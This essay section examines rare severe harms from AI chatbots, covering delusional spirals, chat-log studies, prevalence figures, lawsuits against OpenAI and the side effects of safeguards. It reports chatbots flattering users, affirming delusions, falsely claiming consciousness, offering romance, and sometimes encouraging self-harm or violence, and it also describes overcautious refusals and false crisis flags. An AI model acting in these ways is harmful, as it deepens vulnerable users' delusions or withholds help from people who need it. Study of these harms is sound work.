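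Zhao and colleagues want developers to design assistants that actively support contact between people. In the invented example, the new employee can ask both the assistant and the man at the next desk. If she asks him 20 questions a year and takes the other 40 to the assistant, she keeps the friendship and still saves time worth 2 points. But an assistant that answered every question with "Have you asked a colleague?" would be irritating, and many users would reasonably find it paternalistic.

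## Rare severe harms and the side effects of preventing them

Most of the trials described so far found average effects on wellbeing close to zero, but such an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an assistant makes 999 of every 1,000 people better off by 0.1 points on the invented 100-point scale and makes the remaining person worse off by 50 points. The average effect is a gain of about 0.05 points, so the assistant looks harmless or even slightly good, but with a billion users, a million people would each lose 50 points.

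Rare harms are hard to detect by counting the people who get worse, because many people get worse for other reasons. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 7% of participants got worse whatever they had talked about. If 7% of people get worse without an assistant and 8% with it, researchers need roughly 11,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assistant harms only one extra person in a thousand, raising the figure from 7.0% to 7.1%, they need about a million in each group. Even if none of the 2,028 participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 700.

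Researchers can detect a rare harm with far fewer people if they count an outcome that seldom happens otherwise. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be hospitalized with psychosis anyway, and an assistant causes one more in 10,000 to be. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase. If they instead counted everyone who got worse for any reason, about 7% of people, they would need about 100 million in each group to detect the same one extra case in 10,000. But researchers have to know which harm to count, and so far they have learned that mostly from individual cases.

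### How an assistant can strengthen a delusion

Many of these cases involve delusions, beliefs that people keep despite strong evidence against them. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. Journalists often write of "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that such terms describe reported cases and are not a diagnosis.

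*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conversation with an assistant could make a delusion worse. A user might mention a suspicion that his colleagues are watching him. The assistant, whose training rewarded agreement, treats this as reasonable. He takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The assistant adapts to the conversation so far, so its next reply goes further too. A friend would probably object at some point, or get bored and change the subject.

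A small invented calculation shows how this could hurt a few people and leave everyone else alone. Score the strength of a suspicion from 0 to 100, starting at 10, and suppose that each exchange multiplies it by

user's factor × assistant's factor.

The user's factor is the share of the suspicion that remains from one exchange to the next, after sleep, contact with other people and second thoughts. The assistant's factor is above 1 if the assistant affirms the suspicion and below 1 if the assistant questions it.

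| Strength of the suspicion after 50 exchanges | Affirming assistant (1.1) | Questioning assistant (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| A vulnerable user (0.95) | 90 | 0 |

The vulnerable user's suspicion grows by only 4.5% per exchange, so someone judging one reply at a time would see little wrong. Real beliefs don't follow such a simple rule, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* similarly argues from clinical experience that a minority of users drift into trouble over days or weeks, so safety tests should follow whole conversations.

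Dohnány and colleagues tested part of their account by having GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying incident at work. They instructed the chatbot side to adopt set personas, some of them paranoid. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The result shows that a paranoid user can make a model more paranoid, but because no people took part, it doesn't show how far people follow a model.

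Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom they found through a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human raters on 78% of a sample.

By these labels, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or to be conscious. The chatbots were much more likely than usual to express romantic interest just after the user had done so, and conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people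 who were already deeply involved may have been more romantic.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56% of these cases, but in 10% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. Users wrote about violence against others in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them about a third of the time.

These people took part because something had already gone badly wrong, so the study can't show how common such conversations are or how many people have similar ones without being harmed.

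Newer models do better with the same material. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had a range of models write the next reply to 589 excerpts from such logs. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Part of that gap exists because the researchers looked for excerpts with bad replies. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50%, so the fairer comparison is 50% with 16%.

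Long conversations remained a problem. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. Each model also had to continue a conversation that another model had already led astray. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes, and a model that does this badly might never make those mistakes itself.

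### How many people?

In October 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a search of the records of 215,712 mental health patients. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that a rise in patients with AI-related delusions prompted the search. According to the Korean site Prism Agenda, the researchers found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychotic symptoms chatbot use had apparently made worse. In 18 of these patients, the chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs they already held. It seems to have started the symptoms in only three.

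Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three in a separate group of 17 who used chatbots for everyday purposes. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable. The difference is large, but both groups are very small, and staff may also ask more questions about recent habits when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

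The 0.013% is probably too low, because a chatbot appears in the records only if someone mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down. A Danish team found 38 patients with apparent harm among nearly 54,000, most often worsened delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, team leader Søren Dinesen Østergaard calls these cases the tip of the iceberg and advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. His team also found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms. Neither study compared patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't.

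OpenAI can see the conversations of people who never go to a hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three groups of users. The last column converts these to numbers of people, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week at about that time.

| What the conversation suggests | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
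| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures a lot. The figures cover people who seem to be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Some may open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. Without the same estimate for people who don't use ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether 0.15% is high, low or normal.

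### The lawsuits and what would prove them right

Families have gone to court over some of the worst cases. In 2024, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused addiction, delusions and suicides. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, as well as suits by Florida and British Columbia, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

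On 14 October 2026, eight more US states sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests for safety (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents about personal matters. The states still have to prove these allegations.

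OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users, keeps improving them and wants rules for the whole industry. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of OpenAI's protections don't work as intended and wants the company to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they do.

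*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This is a weak defence because the average would still be under 15 minutes if 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent 12 minutes.

It is much harder to establish whether an assistant caused a particular tragedy than whether its replies were bad. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people would develop psychosis in a year without using an assistant, and 30 would if they used one. Among 800 million users, 160,000 would become ill anyway, some of them after long conversations with the assistant that played no part in their illness. The assistant would cause one in three of all the cases among users, but a case file might not show whether it caused that particular case.

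A single case can still be informative if symptoms fade when someone stops using a chatbot and return when they start again. Doctors look for the same pattern when they suspect a drug reaction. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues) describes a young woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and whose chatbot encouraged her. She recovered with treatment but relapsed three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily, and any of the three could have caused the relapse.

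Dated chat logs would help more, because they can show whether the delusion or the affirmation came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their treatment records. But a belief may have grown for weeks before the patient typed it. A developer could get the most convincing evidence by releasing a less affirming version to a random half of its users and, with their consent, counting hospital admissions in both halves. By the earlier calculation, that might take several hundred thousand people, far more than a university could recruit but a small share of ChatGPT's users.

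### Missing someone at risk, or treating a well person as ill

A developer can try to protect people without waiting for proof, but any safeguard that responds to signs of danger will sometimes respond to the wrong person. For example, a woman who wants help with her wording after a quarrel might type "I could kill her" and get a crisis message instead.

Such mistakes are common when the danger is rare. An invented example has a million users, of whom 700 (OpenAI's 0.07%) are at risk. A sensitive detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A strict one catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. In the third column, the assistant also asks the people flagged by the sensitive detector what they mean. After they answer, it keeps the flag on 90% of those who really are at risk and 10% of the others.

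| Per million users | Sensitive | Strict | Sensitive, then a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 630 | 420 | 567 |
| At risk and missed | 70 | 280 | 133 |
| Well but flagged | 9,993 | 999 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 30% | 36% |

Of every 17 people the sensitive detector flags, 16 are well. The strict detector is right more often but misses four times as many people at risk. Asking a question first produces the same number of false alarms as the strict detector and misses fewer people at risk. This assumes that a good question exists and that people answer honestly, which someone who wants to hide a plan will not do.

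The right setting depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Switching from the strict detector to the sensitive one reaches 210 more people at risk and wrongly flags about 9,000 more who are well. That is worth doing if helping one person at risk does over 43 times as much good as one false alarm does harm. A line of text with a helpline number probably passes this test. Calling the police or locking someone out of their account may not, because a false alarm would do real damage. So a developer should use a stricter setting for more drastic responses.

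OpenAI makes the same point about false alarms in a footnote, comparing its detectors to tests for a rare disease. The detectors also miss real problems. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT has let through content it should have blocked, usually because a detector rated the content as less serious than it was. An assistant's own forecasts would not be a reliable backup, because language models predict too narrow a range of outcomes and so miss many of the people who are doing very badly.

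### When a safeguard does harm

The bluntest safeguard is to withdraw a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described grief at losing what they thought of as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be 800,000 people out of 800 million users.

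GPT-4o was also the model in most of the harmful chat logs, so removing it may well have protected some people while hurting others. The protests don't show how long the grief lasted. They also leave out people who were relieved, or whose delusions faded because the model was no longer there to affirm them.

In February 2023, the makers of the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that those who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. A person who confides in a companion every evening can lose a lot when it suddenly changes.

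A sudden change to a chatbot could be dangerous for someone who is already deluded. Several of the people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs feared the company would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and some performed elaborate rituals to preserve it. One man believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted revenge on its staff. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) refers to another man, aged 35, who grieved after a chatbot service changed and then became aggressive towards his family and the police. These are single cases, and both men had apparently been unwell beforehand. They are a reason to warn people before a change and to make it gradually, as doctors do with drugs that are hard to stop, though nobody has tested whether that works for chatbots.

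Refusals and referrals to helplines have subtler side effects. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, so an assistant that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide withholds something useful. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are self-reports, and people the app had harmed may have stopped using it before the survey. But cutting off all such conversations would very likely hurt some people. Steven Siddals and his colleagues interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, and some had felt rejected when they got a safety message in a bad moment.

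OpenAI's 2025 changes try to avoid this by having ChatGPT stay in the conversation while it mentions a helpline or suggests talking to a friend. The company also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It consulted more than 170 clinicians and reports these results:

| What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies in real use that fell short of its rules | 65–80% fewer than before the update |
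| Undesired replies in hard cases, as judged by clinicians | 39–52% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Hard mental health conversations handled as intended, by an automated test | 92%, up from 27% |
| Agreement between clinicians about whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% |

This is probably a real improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* notes that the company built the new tests from cases its models handled badly, so the 27% doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary replies were bad. But every row is about replies, so the results don't show how many users called the helpline, took the break, felt insulted or moved to an app with fewer rules. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies, which suggests that even experts don't know exactly what an assistant should say.

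Age limits have a similar problem. Character.AI has stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which protects teenagers who were becoming attached to them but also takes those conversations away from teenagers who were not. Companies must also work out who is under 18. Altman has said OpenAI will treat users as minors when it is unsure of their age, so some adults will get the restricted version by mistake, including adults who want to talk about suicide in a story or in their own lives.

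Colder replies seem to leave the average user little worse off, judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial. But the trial didn't test what happens when a warm assistant turns cold after someone has used it for a year.

Developers could learn much more about safeguards than they have. Safeguards are easier to study than rare harms because the people they affect have already been flagged, so developers don't have to search for them among millions of users. A company could randomly give flagged users one of two replies that clinicians consider acceptable, such as a helpline number alone or the number with an offer to keep talking, and ask them a week later whether they had contacted anyone. If 20% had done so after the first reply and 25% after the second, about 1,100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The company should also question people who were wrongly flagged, because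 they bear the safeguard's side effects.

### Where each view would draw the line

Someone who thinks approval should guide the assistant would let adults keep the model they like, and would require strong evidence before a detector flags anyone, because a false alarm treats a competent person as incompetent. But a person in a psychotic episode is likely to approve of the replies that make it worse. Mill's argument was about people able to manage their own affairs, so a defender of the approval view can make an exception for psychosis without giving up the principle. People could also give the assistant instructions in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, could tell it while well to stop encouraging grand plans if they start writing at four in the morning. This is a good idea for people who know their own risk, but most of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode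 and would have had no reason to set it up.

A developer aiming at long-term wellbeing would choose the setting that does the most good overall, and so would accept many false alarms if each did little harm. The developer also has to decide how to weigh a few large losses against many small gains. The assistant at the start of this section raises total wellbeing, since 999 people gain a total of 99.9 points and one person loses 50. If the developer counts severe losses double, the loss becomes 100 points, which slightly outweighs the gains. Counting severe losses at least double seems to match how most people think about ruined lives, but the developer can't get the exact weight from a wellbeing questionnaire.

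Unlike the other views, limiting influence can protect vulnerable people without identifying them. In the invented calculation, replacing the affirming assistant with the questioning one stops the vulnerable user's suspicion from growing and doesn't change anyone else's. Moore and colleagues similarly recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be conscious or express romantic or platonic interest in users. This seems a sensible default for new users, but it offers less guidance about people who are already attached or deluded, because withdrawing the companion and arguing with the delusion both strongly influence the mind.

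People who want to test assistants like treatments can't wait for a trial with a million people in each group. Dohnány and colleagues suggest borrowing from drug safety, where Britain's "yellow card" scheme lets people report suspected side effects after a medicine is on sale. Users, teachers and therapists could similarly report suspected harm from chatbots. Such reports can reveal a new kind of harm, but can't show how common it is. A developer could still set a threshold for acting on them. If it normally gets two reports of hospital admissions a month, chance alone would produce seven or more in less than one month in 200, so seven in the month after an update would be a reason to investigate. But reports also increase when newspapers cover the subject, so someone would have to read all seven before deciding whether to withdraw the update and, if so, how to do that for people who had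 come to rely on it.
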